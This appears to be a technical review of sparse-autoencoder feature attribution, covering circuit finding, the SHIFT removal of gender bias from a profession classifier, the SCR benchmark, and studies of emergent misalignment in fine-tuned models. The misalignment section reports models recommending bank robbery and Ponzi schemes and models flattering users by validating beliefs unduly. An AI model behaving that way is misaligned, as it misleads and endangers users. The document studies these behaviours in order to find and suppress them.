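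They grouped tokens by role (inputs, arrows, outputs, line breaks and so on) instead of treating each position separately or summing over the whole prompt. Each feature has one score per role. This distinguishes a feature that acts on the arrows from one that acts on the outputs, without requiring the examples to line up word for word.

They also had to change the target from the log-probability of the final output alone to a score over every output except the first. With the original target, features relevant to the task often had strongly negative effects at the earlier example pairs. They suspect that the gradient became too weak on its way back to those pairs, or that the model predicted the last output largely by copying from earlier in the prompt. The new target gave more weight to the features that solve the task. They computed the gradients the simpler way, without inserting dictionaries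 into the model.

The estimates were less accurate than in Pythia-70M. Correlations between estimated and exact effects were fairly low before layer 6, and features outside the residual stream had adequate estimates only in the last third of the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues list the quality of their dictionaries, the harder task and the grouping of tokens as possible causes, but they didn't separate the effects of each. They left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers, partly because the estimates were inaccurate and partly because early layers mostly process individual words. Marks and colleagues had left out the first two of Pythia-70M's six layers.

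Within the remaining layers, circuits of 500 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.6. This isn't directly comparable with the agreement results, because Kharlapenko and colleagues set ablated features to zero instead of their mean and left more than half of the model untouched. Disabling the behaviour took several hundred nodes, whereas a few were enough for agreement. The circuits were specific, though. Ablating the top nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3 did little harm to most other tasks, except closely related ones, such as other translation tasks.

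Kharlapenko and colleagues also used the rankings to find a kind of feature they hadn't known about. They had already found features that fire on the arrow, just before the model has to carry out a particular task. Attribution showed that features that fire on the outputs of the example pairs also had large effects. These features detect which task the examples demonstrate. Ablating them made the corresponding arrow features less active for most tasks, which supports the idea that the task-detecting features drive the arrow features.

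Arora and colleagues studied the same agreement task in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs to find circuits and 40 to test them. Their results weaken the original comparison between SAE features and neurons. The "neurons" in that comparison were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside the MLP, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

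Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the rest of the gap. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten, and runs it through a linearised version of the model. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the current prompt and makes similar substitutions for the other nonlinear steps. With RelP, about 200 hidden units gave almost perfect faithfulness. Results improved only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream. The small size of feature circuits is therefore a weaker argument for using an SAE than it seemed in 2024, and the case for SAEs depends more on whether people can read the features. The interpretability ratings don't settle that question, because the only neurons rated were of the older kind.

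*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes another approach, which trains an on-off switch for each feature instead of ranking the features. The training leaves as few features on as possible while the model still performs the task. On tasks that included subject-verb agreement, this gave smaller circuits than a threshold on integrated gradients and recovered more of the logit difference.

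## A profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues also used attribution to repair a profession classifier that relied on gender. Their procedure, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), is for training data in which an unwanted clue predicts the labels as well as the intended one does. This can happen when each class's examples come from a different source. They also mention language models trained on human feedback, where winning the overseer's approval and behaving well may earn the same reward. Unlike most other remedies, SHIFT doesn't need labelled examples in which the two clues predict different labels.

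### The classifier

The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They trained the classifier on the ambiguous set and tested it on the balanced one.

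The classifier is a linear probe, a logistic regression on a model's internal activations. Its input is the residual stream at the end of Pythia-70M's second-to-last layer, averaged over all tokens in each biography. Training the probe didn't change the language model.

On the balanced set, the probe identified the profession correctly 61.9 percent of the time. When its answers were scored as guesses about gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female, they were correct 87.4 percent of the time. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50 percent on this second measure. These figures imply that the probe was right about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the male nurses and female professors.

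### From attribution to ablation

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Score every feature by its effect on the classifier's log-loss over the training data, and keep those with large scores.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same training data, with those features still at zero.

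The target in the first step is −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label y for biography x. A biography has no natural paired input to supply patch values, so the baseline value is zero. Marks and colleagues kept the features with an absolute score above 0.1, which left 67 in the circuit.

With log-loss as the target, a feature that helps the classifier has a negative attribution. In the ambiguous set, a feature that fires on "she" and one that fires on "nurse" both help the classifier recognise nurses. Both belong on the list because the classifier uses both. A reader can't tell from the two scores that only one of the features is a legitimate clue.

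Marks and colleagues judged by hand whether each of the 67 features in the circuit was relevant to profession. For each feature, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. Many features detected gendered pronouns or names. One, in the attention output of layer 3, fired on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née", so they ablated it. They kept a residual-stream feature that fired on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Another feature in the circuit responded to passages about science and academia. In total, they judged 55 features irrelevant.

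The inspection required no further labelled data, but it required features that people could understand. In the ratings described earlier, the top 30 features for this task averaged 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, well above the average for the agreement features. The top neurons averaged 36.0. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them and so couldn't decide which to remove.

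SHIFT is presented as a way to remove unwanted signals without identifying them in advance. The experiment is a weaker test of that claim because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. Still, a list full of pronouns and first names would probably have alerted someone who didn't know.

### How much gender the edit removed

All figures below are percentages on the balanced set. The last column is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

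| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

The oracle is a probe trained on the balanced set with the true profession labels. SHIFT with retraining matched its average accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group, without any examples of male nurses or female professors. Ablation raised profession accuracy by 26.6 points, and retraining added another 4.6.

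The retraining used the same ambiguous set, in which gender predicted every label, so the new probe could have learned to use gender again. It didn't, and gender accuracy fell slightly further, probably because the 55 ablated features had carried most of the gender information that reached the probe. Any gender information left in the other features or the error terms was evidently less useful than the information about profession.

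Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method that also doesn't need balanced data. It scores each biography's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a probe on those 20 scores alone. Someone has to list the relevant concepts beforehand, whereas in SHIFT a person picks out the irrelevant ones from a list produced by attribution. SHIFT did better on all three measures, even before retraining.

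### What the skylines needed that SHIFT did without

The two skylines estimate what ablation could achieve if researchers used labels to choose which units to remove. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 features in the circuit with the largest effects on predicting gender in the balanced set. For the neuron skyline, they did the same with 55 neurons, setting each to its mean activation.

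The feature skyline needed a new target because the original one can't separate profession from gender. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to "nurse" and z is the corresponding logit, the slope of the log-loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. With gender labels instead, y is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. In the ambiguous set, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, so y is the same for every biography under either labeling. The two targets are therefore the same function on this set, and every feature gets the same score from both.

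The profession and gender labels give different slopes only for female professors and male nurses, the two groups that the ambiguous set leaves out. For a female professor, the slope is p with the profession label and p − 1 with the gender label, which have opposite signs. A feature that fires on "she" raises z, which increases the profession loss and lowers the gender loss. Across the balanced set, that feature lowers the gender loss for women in both professions. A feature that fires on "RN" lowers the gender loss for female nurses but raises it for male nurses, so much of its total effect cancels. Ranking features by their effect on gender prediction should therefore put the gender features near the top.

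This ranking requires gender labels and biographies from all four groups, and SHIFT is designed for cases where these are unavailable. The people inspecting the features relied instead on their general knowledge that a person's pronouns don't qualify them for nursing. Their choices did as well on the two averages as those based on labels. Ablating the whole circuit would have removed the nursing and academia features too.

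SHIFT appears to beat the feature skyline on the worst group, but the skyline's figure of 62.9 is inconsistent with the other two in its row. With four groups of equal size, accuracies of 88.5 for profession and 54.3 for gender imply an average of 84.2 for male nurses and female professors. Neither of those groups can score below 68.4, because the other can't score above 100, and the same calculation gives a higher minimum for the remaining two groups. The three figures may come from different samples, or one of them may be wrong. SHIFT's match with the skyline on the averages is therefore safer evidence than its lead on the worst group.

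### Dictionaries fitted to the subject

SHIFT can remove only what the dictionary has captured as features. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested whether a dictionary adapted to biographies would help. They started from general-purpose SAEs for Pythia-70M, used five biographies as a query to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from the Pile, and trained the SAEs further on that text. They also repeated the comparison with only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 features, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many relevant concepts. These are the results before retraining the probe:

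| Dictionary | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Specialised, full size | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 |
| General, 4,096 features | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 |
| Specialised, 4,096 features | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 |

The gain of 12.5 points on the worst group at full size is hard to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues replaced human judgement with the feature skyline, and chose how many features to ablate, from 1 to 200, by profession accuracy on a development set. But their figures for the general dictionary are identical to the ones Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement. If they copied those figures, the comparison changes both the dictionary and the selection method, and some of the gain may come from the tuning. After retraining, the gap on the worst group shrinks to half a point.

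The smaller dictionaries give a clearer result because the earlier paper has no corresponding figures, and the figures for these dictionaries probably share one selection method. With the reduced general dictionary, retraining didn't help much either. Gender accuracy stayed at 68.8 percent, and worst-group accuracy reached only 57.1 percent. Ablating features can't remove gender information that no feature represents. That information remains in the error term, where a retrained probe can find it. With the reduced specialised dictionary, retraining raised worst-group accuracy to 88.5 percent.

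### From SHIFT to an automatic benchmark

Because a person has to read the features, SHIFT is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned it into an automatic metric called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It starts with a biased probe, ablates a fixed number of features associated with the unwanted signal, and measures how far the probe's accuracy recovers. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the score as

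SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained without the bias. A score of 1 means full recovery. Before retraining, the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, by this formula. The benchmark uses Bias in Bios and a set of Amazon reviews, in which product category and sentiment replace profession and gender.

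SCR uses labels for the unwanted signal to choose the features, so it automates the feature skyline and leaves out the human step. According to *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, it ranks features by their attribution to a second probe, trained on the unwanted label. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) instead describes a ranking by the difference in mean activation between examples with and without the unwanted attribute, which involves no gradient. Even if the ranking uses attribution, SCR doesn't test the linear estimate. The probe reads the same activation that the SAE decomposes, and its logit is a linear function of that activation, so the estimate of a feature's effect on the logit is exact.

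Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and focused on ablating 20 features. On Gemma-2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, scored best at the usual levels of sparsity. For most other types, the score fell as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split a broad concept into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. If they are right, someone using SHIFT with a larger dictionary would have to read more features to remove the same bias. Matryoshka SAEs didn't show the same advantage on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions weakly.

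Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited the benchmark and recommended against using SCR. He built tests from synthetic activations with 16,384 known features, which let him measure directly how well each SAE had recovered them. When he ablated ten features, the standard number in his audit, SCR had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true quality of the SAEs. But a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the unwanted signal in these tests consists of only one or two known features. With a perfect dictionary, one or two ablations would remove it, and the remaining eight or nine could only damage something else.

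With 500 ablated features, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin found a similar problem in SAEs he trained on Gemma-2 2B. Their scores at 500 features fell during training, and even at ten features, the scores of two of the four SAEs fell. SCR does detect gross failure, since shuffling the decoder directions of a working SAE reduced its score from 0.21 to about zero. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still uses SCR with 2 to 100 ablated features, although the correlations in the synthetic tests were already negative at 50 and 100.

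## Misaligned completions from an OpenAI model

The profession classifier gives one probability per biography, which is easy to use as a target. But a chatbot's harmful answer may run to hundreds of words, and often no single token makes it harmful. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applies attribution to whole answers of this kind from OpenAI models. The target is the log-loss of a completion, the full text a model writes in reply to a prompt.

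### Selecting features by change in activation

The attribution method replaced one that compared two models. OpenAI researchers had used the older method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o further on insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks for ten ways to make money quickly. The original GPT-4o suggests freelancing and selling valuables, while a version trained further on incorrect car maintenance advice suggests robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

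In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the features behind this change using an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these features and had another model grade the replies. A "toxic persona" feature, which fires on speech by morally questionable characters, caused the most misalignment, with 57 percent of replies misaligned. Several of the next strongest features fire on sarcasm.

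Change in activation was a rough guide to a feature's effect. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase in activation, and six of the ten strongest features for steering ranked below 200th. Fine-tuning also changes many features that seem unrelated to the bad behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used activation changes to choose features in four open-weight models, and most of the features with the largest changes had labels unrelated to alignment, such as conversation structure or particular tokens.

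The older method also needs two closely related models, only one of which shows the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to use a single model and select features by their effect on its output.

### The loss of a whole completion

OpenAI researchers had ranked features by gradient before. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a search in GPT-2 that used hand-written prompts and the difference in logits between "positive" and "negative" next tokens. The search quickly found a profanity feature, and setting it to negative values made the model swear much less. A target like this works well when a single token separates the two behaviours, but harmful advice can begin with the same words as good advice.

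The log-loss takes in every token of the completion. For a completion C with tokens c₁ to cₙ, it is

L(C) = −[log P(c₁) + log P(c₂) + … + log P(cₙ)]

where each probability depends on the prompt and on the completion's earlier tokens. (Some versions divide the sum by n.) As before, g is the gradient of the target, taken here with respect to the activation a at each token of the prompt.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then ask how the loss would change if the activation contained only the usual amount of a feature's decoder direction d. If d has length 1, the dot product a·d measures how far the activation extends along d. This is the activation's projection onto d. They replace it with ā·d, where ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The edit shifts the activation by (ā·d − a·d)d, so the first-order estimate of the change in the loss is

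δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A positive score means the loss should rise when the feature returns to its usual level, so the feature made the completion more likely. The sign is therefore the reverse of the one in the SHIFT experiment. Suppose g·d is −0.2, the projection is 3 and its usual value is 1. The score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and returning the feature to its usual level should divide the completion's probability by about 1.5.

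The score is averaged over all tokens of the prompt and excludes the completion, so the list can't include a feature that first becomes active partway through the completion. For instance, if a model writes one sarcastic sentence by chance and then continues in the same tone, the features that sustain the sarcasm may be missing.

### What each subtraction removes

Subtracting ā removes whatever is present at about the same level on nearly every prompt. The remaining scores still reflect everything about the prompt that made the completion likely, including its language, its topic and the fact that someone asked a question. To remove these shared influences, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion C′ from the same prompt, one without the behaviour, and subtract its score. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same whichever completion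 follows. Only the gradients differ, and the difference simplifies to

δ(C) − δ(C′) = −((g_C − g_C′)·d)((a − ā)·d)

where g_C and g_C′ are the gradients of the two losses. This equals the attribution for a single target, log P(C) − log P(C′). It is the same kind of comparison as "Mary" minus "John", with two passages in place of two words. If both completions open with the same sentence, that sentence contributes the same terms to both sums and drops out.

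The score estimates which features made the harmful answer more probable relative to the harmless one. It can't explain why the model gave the harmful answer on one occasion and the harmless one on another, because the activations at the end of the prompt were identical both times and random sampling decided which answer the model wrote.

Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording. Scoring features has this advantage over scoring input words or pixels because the same feature can recur across prompts.

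Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using completions sampled from the model itself. Unlike the gradient alone, attribution is meant to find features that were active on the prompt and caused the completion. If the text came from a person or another model, the model under study might almost never write it. The formula would still rank features, but there would be little behaviour to explain. They don't test this argument by comparing sampled completions with text from other sources.

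*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by contrast, computed attributions to hard-coded completions in experiments that injected 400 concepts into a model's activations. It scored attention heads and other parts of the model instead of SAE features. Several tokens that mark a change of speaker had high scores in the middle and later layers. Fixed completions can make it easier to compare results across concepts, but the scores then apply to a chosen wording that the model might not have written itself.

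### Scoring features without the encoder

The score uses the projection a·d instead of the feature's activation f, which earlier methods use. Dupre la Tour and Mossing skip the SAE's encoder for simplicity. The encoder would set most features to zero on any given token, but a projection is almost never exactly zero, so a feature can get a nonzero score without firing.

In the first section's worked example, feature 3 had the direction (0.6, 0.8), an activation of 2 and an attribution of 0.8. If feature 3 were inactive and everything else stayed the same, the activation vector would be (3.5, 0), and its projection onto feature 3's direction would be 3.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. Multiplying by 0.4, the dot product of the gradient with that direction, gives a score of 0.84. Feature 3 therefore scores slightly higher when inactive than when active, because feature 1 and the error term both have components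 along its direction.

The score of 0.84 correctly predicts the effect of removing that direction from the activation, but it doesn't show that feature 3 was active on the prompt. With 2 million features in a space of far fewer dimensions, some directions must overlap. Several features' scores can then count the same part of the activation, so the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

This weakens the claim that attribution finds features that were active on the prompt. A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes when the encoder fires, so it may not apply to a prompt on which the feature was inactive. Steering can't reveal this problem, because it also adds the decoder direction without running the encoder. Running the encoder on the prompts would be a simple way to check which of the top 100 features had fired.

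### The two cases

The first case used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had made it broadly misaligned. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose prompts to which the model sometimes gave acceptable answers and sometimes misaligned ones. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, one acceptable and one misaligned, and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference in attribution between the two.

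Many of these features seemed related to misalignment. For each one, the researchers used the logit lens to find the vocabulary tokens its decoder direction most resembled. The top feature matched "outrage", the second "murdering" and the fourth "fraudulent". Others matched "hypocrisy", "hacker" and "immoral".

The second case used a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate replies and again kept the top 100 features.

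They then tested each feature by steering. They subtracted its decoder direction from the misaligned model's activations to see whether the bad behaviour became rarer, and added it to the activations of a separate, well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both cases, many of the features changed the behaviour as expected.

For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. The attribution lists contained more features that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger, in both cases and both directions of steering. The researchers expect activation differences to do even worse after broader training, which would change many unrelated features, but they didn't test this.

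The lists were equally long, so each method had the same amount of steering to find useful features. But the attribution method also had examples of the good and bad behaviour, while the activation differences came only from comparing two models. Some of the attribution method's advantage may come from those examples rather than the gradient.

A fairer comparison would give both methods the same labelled completions. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work in which Soligo and colleagues used a similar approach without gradients. Soligo and colleagues took the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned completions, and steering an aligned model with the resulting vector made it misaligned. Ranking SAE features by that difference would show how much the gradient adds.

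*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment first rises with steering strength, then falls as the output degenerates. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the strength for each of their strongest features, keeping incoherent replies to at most 10 percent. OpenAI acknowledged that adding a single vector can still be a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning produces.

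### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both cases. Of all the features on either kind of list, it also steered the well-behaved models most strongly towards each behaviour. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the model in that test had shown no misaligned behaviour before steering.

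Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Its decoder direction resembles tokens such as "outrage", "EVERYTHING", "unacceptable" and "utterly". The web texts that activate it most are long, often emotionally charged political arguments. GPT-5 described the completions steered with this feature as provocative, aggressive and incendiary.

One explanation is that the two behaviours share a cause inside the model. Wang and colleagues had proposed that a model learns many personas from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it. A provocative persona might recommend crimes to one user and enthusiastically endorse another's grievances. The steering results fit this account, because adding a single direction to well-behaved models produced both behaviours in newly written replies.

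The other explanation is that the bad completions in both sets had a similar style. Log-loss includes every token, whether it conveys the harmful advice or only the tone. If the misaligned answers were more dramatic than the aligned ones, and the undesirable validations more emphatic than the appropriate replies, a feature for dramatic language would score highly in both sets. Subtracting the second completion wouldn't remove this difference, because it cancels only what the two completions share. Averaging over more pairs wouldn't help if the difference in tone was consistent.

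Steering doesn't rule out that a feature contributed only the tone of the original answers. Such a feature would still increase the model's misalignment score if it made the model write violent or extreme text, because the grading rubric counts the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

Earlier results from Wang and colleagues suggest that tone and harmful content can vary separately. Models fine-tuned on subtly incorrect advice were slightly more misaligned on average than those trained on obviously incorrect advice, yet they gave fewer satirical or absurd answers. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature also reproduced only some of the effects of fine-tuning. The steered model made illegal recommendations in 54 percent of replies on the relevant test but no factual errors, whereas the models fine-tuned on incorrect health advice made factual errors more than 80 percent of the time.

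The evidence for a shared style is therefore at least as good as the evidence for a shared cause. The tokens, the web texts and the steered completions all suggest a heated style, and none of them is specific to bad advice or undue agreement. The steering results show that this style can lead to both behaviours, but not that it did so in the two misaligned models. To separate the explanations, researchers could use pairs matched for tone, such as calm harmful advice and calm sound advice, and check whether the provocative feature still ranks first. They could also compare heated but harmless replies with calm ones. A high score for the feature in that comparison would suggest that it mostly tracks style.

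### Steps the study left untested

Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't compare their scores with exact ablation, and the agreement on two short Claude 3 Sonnet prompts doesn't show how accurate the estimate is for the loss of a long completion. The scores estimate how the probability of an existing completion would change if a feature returned to its usual level. Steering doesn't test that directly, since it involves adding a chosen amount of the feature and counting how often new completions show the behaviour.

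The steering test could also give misleading results for features that protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion post from December 2025, examined the features whose activations fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature whose activation fell most, which the post calls the "assistant persona" feature, is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models. However, many of the features that were best at realigning these models caused only limited misalignment when suppressed in the original model.

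With a mean baseline, a feature like this can score highly because it is below its usual level, which correctly suggests that its absence contributed to the output. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their misaligned models by suppressing features. Suppressing this one further wouldn't help, so it could look like a false positive when the right test would be to restore it to its usual level.

The method also needs paired completions, so it only works on prompts where the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. If the model always misbehaves on a prompt, there is no good completion to subtract, and if it misbehaves once in 100,000 replies, finding examples takes a lot of sampling. Someone also has to know what behaviour to look for before sorting the completions. Selecting the features requires only one model, as intended, but the test of steering towards misalignment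 used a second, well-behaved one.

No replication of either case appears to have been published as of October 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released that year, Anthropic mentions SAE features and attribution graphs, a related technique that traces influence through several layers, among the interpretability methods it tried in its alignment assessment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* is closer in subject, but it selects features by activation change, as Wang and colleagues did. Its fine-tuned open-weight models gave misaligned answers about 17 to 35 percent of the time. If individual prompts produced both aligned and misaligned answers, outside researchers could collect the pairs they need from models like these.

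## Attribution compared with correlation and with the gradient alone

Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) set two features to zero on this prompt, one at a time. A statistical method had ranked one of them first for questions about national languages and the other 23rd. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. A single backward pass on the unedited prompt predicted both changes closely.

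Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that admitted only cases where attribution had done better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. To measure that, they tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one residual-stream SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks include capitals, languages, antonyms, arithmetic and sentences like the one about John and Mary. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The target is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

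The ranking comes from FDFI (flow-disentangled feature importance), which fits a linear model to predict the target from the features' average activations, adjusts for correlations between features, and keeps the features whose importance is statistically significant. Like plain correlation, FDFI uses only naturally occurring activations and outputs and needs no backward pass.

### What observed activations leave open

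Ablation and steering change one feature and hold the rest of the activation fixed, which rarely happens in natural text. Guo and colleagues show why this matters with an activation H = (X, X), whose two coordinates vary from prompt to prompt but are always equal. The target is the second coordinate, F = x₂. A linear probe fitted to the first coordinate has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the target by 1. The true effect is 0, because the edit doesn't change the second coordinate.

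A target equal to the first coordinate, the second, or their average would produce exactly the same data, so more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. We could only do that by changing one coordinate without the other or by looking inside the model.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an edit moves the activation in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, the observations are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign. This happens easily in small samples. Guo and colleagues compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length, and no evaluation group has more than eleven prompts. The differences between eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, while the activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates at every token. For the median feature, more than 99.9 percent of a steering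 edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed.

The proof is less relevant to large and varied datasets, where the activations may vary in every direction. Correlations can still mislead there, but the data would rule out some possible effects. Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need to infer the effect of a small edit from correlations, since the gradient gives it directly.

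### Three sources of the gap

A correlation ranks features but doesn't say how much an edit will change the target. To get such a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a linear probe for each feature. It regresses the target on how far the final token's activation extends along the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying the probe's coefficient by the average size of the edit gives the probe-implied change. They compare this with the first-order estimate from the gradient and show that the gap has exactly three parts:

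probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

Attribution here is the predicted change itself, so a positive value means that the edit should raise the target. Guo and colleagues give a small example in which each part accounts for the whole gap:

| Part of the gap | Activation | Target | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
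| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. The line through the two observed points of x³ has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term comes from a mismatch between what varies with the feature in the data and what the edit changes. In the (X, X) example, the second coordinate moves in the data but not in the edit. The mismatch can also involve tokens. If a feature fires only on early tokens, a probe on the final token will predict that ablating the feature has no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

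The edit-gradient covariance arises when the size of the edit and the slope of the target vary together across prompts. This happens in ablation, where the edit grows with the feature's activation, but not in steering by a fixed amount. In the table's example, the activation, edit and slope are all 0 on half the prompts. On the other half, the edit is −2 and the slope is 1, so their product averages −1 across all prompts. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives −0.5.

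In this last example, however, the probe is right about the real effect. Ablation lowers the target from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest, for an average change of −0.5. Attribution gives twice that because it is calculated as if the slope stayed at 1 all the way down to zero. The formula explains why the probe and the gradient disagree, but we need real edits to tell which is closer to the real effect.

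### Predicting real edits

The first-order estimate of the effect of steering a feature by one unit is the average slope of the target along the feature's decoder direction, not multiplied by the feature's activation. Among the features that FDFI selected, the median ratio of this slope to the probe coefficient was 2.8 to 4.6 percent, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term both had medians between 41 and 92 percent of the coefficient.

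Noise could produce a similar pattern, because a coefficient estimated from few prompts may be large by chance. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the true coefficient equalled the slope and only noise separated the two. The median ratio in the simulations was between 6.7 and 22.6 percent, and all 20,000 simulated medians for each model were above the observed one. The evidence for individual features is weaker, because the tests found a significant gap for 227 of the 756 combinations of feature and task. Opposite signs were no more common overall than noise would produce.

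FDFI averages activations over the whole prompt, so the final-token probe may be too easy to beat. In a follow-up analysis, Guo and colleagues fitted probes to similar averages. These probes rarely missed an edit altogether, but they still typically overstated the effect of ablation several times over.

They then compared both predictions with the measured effects of steering. For each task, they took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients and steered each by a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. In all 380 cases, the slope had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient, which was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The slope's accuracy is unsurprising, because a slope must match the effect of a small enough step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent.

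Ablating single features is a harder test, since the size of the edit depends on the feature's activation rather than on the researcher. For each model, the table gives the share of ablations for which each method predicted the right sign and the correlation between predicted and real effects:

| Model | Right sign, attribution | Right sign, probe | Correlation, attribution | Correlation, probe |
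|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement is below the 50 percent expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token, so its low figures are partly due to leaving out the other tokens. On the two Gemma models, attribution nearly always gave the right direction of the effect, but the correlations show that it was much less reliable about the size.

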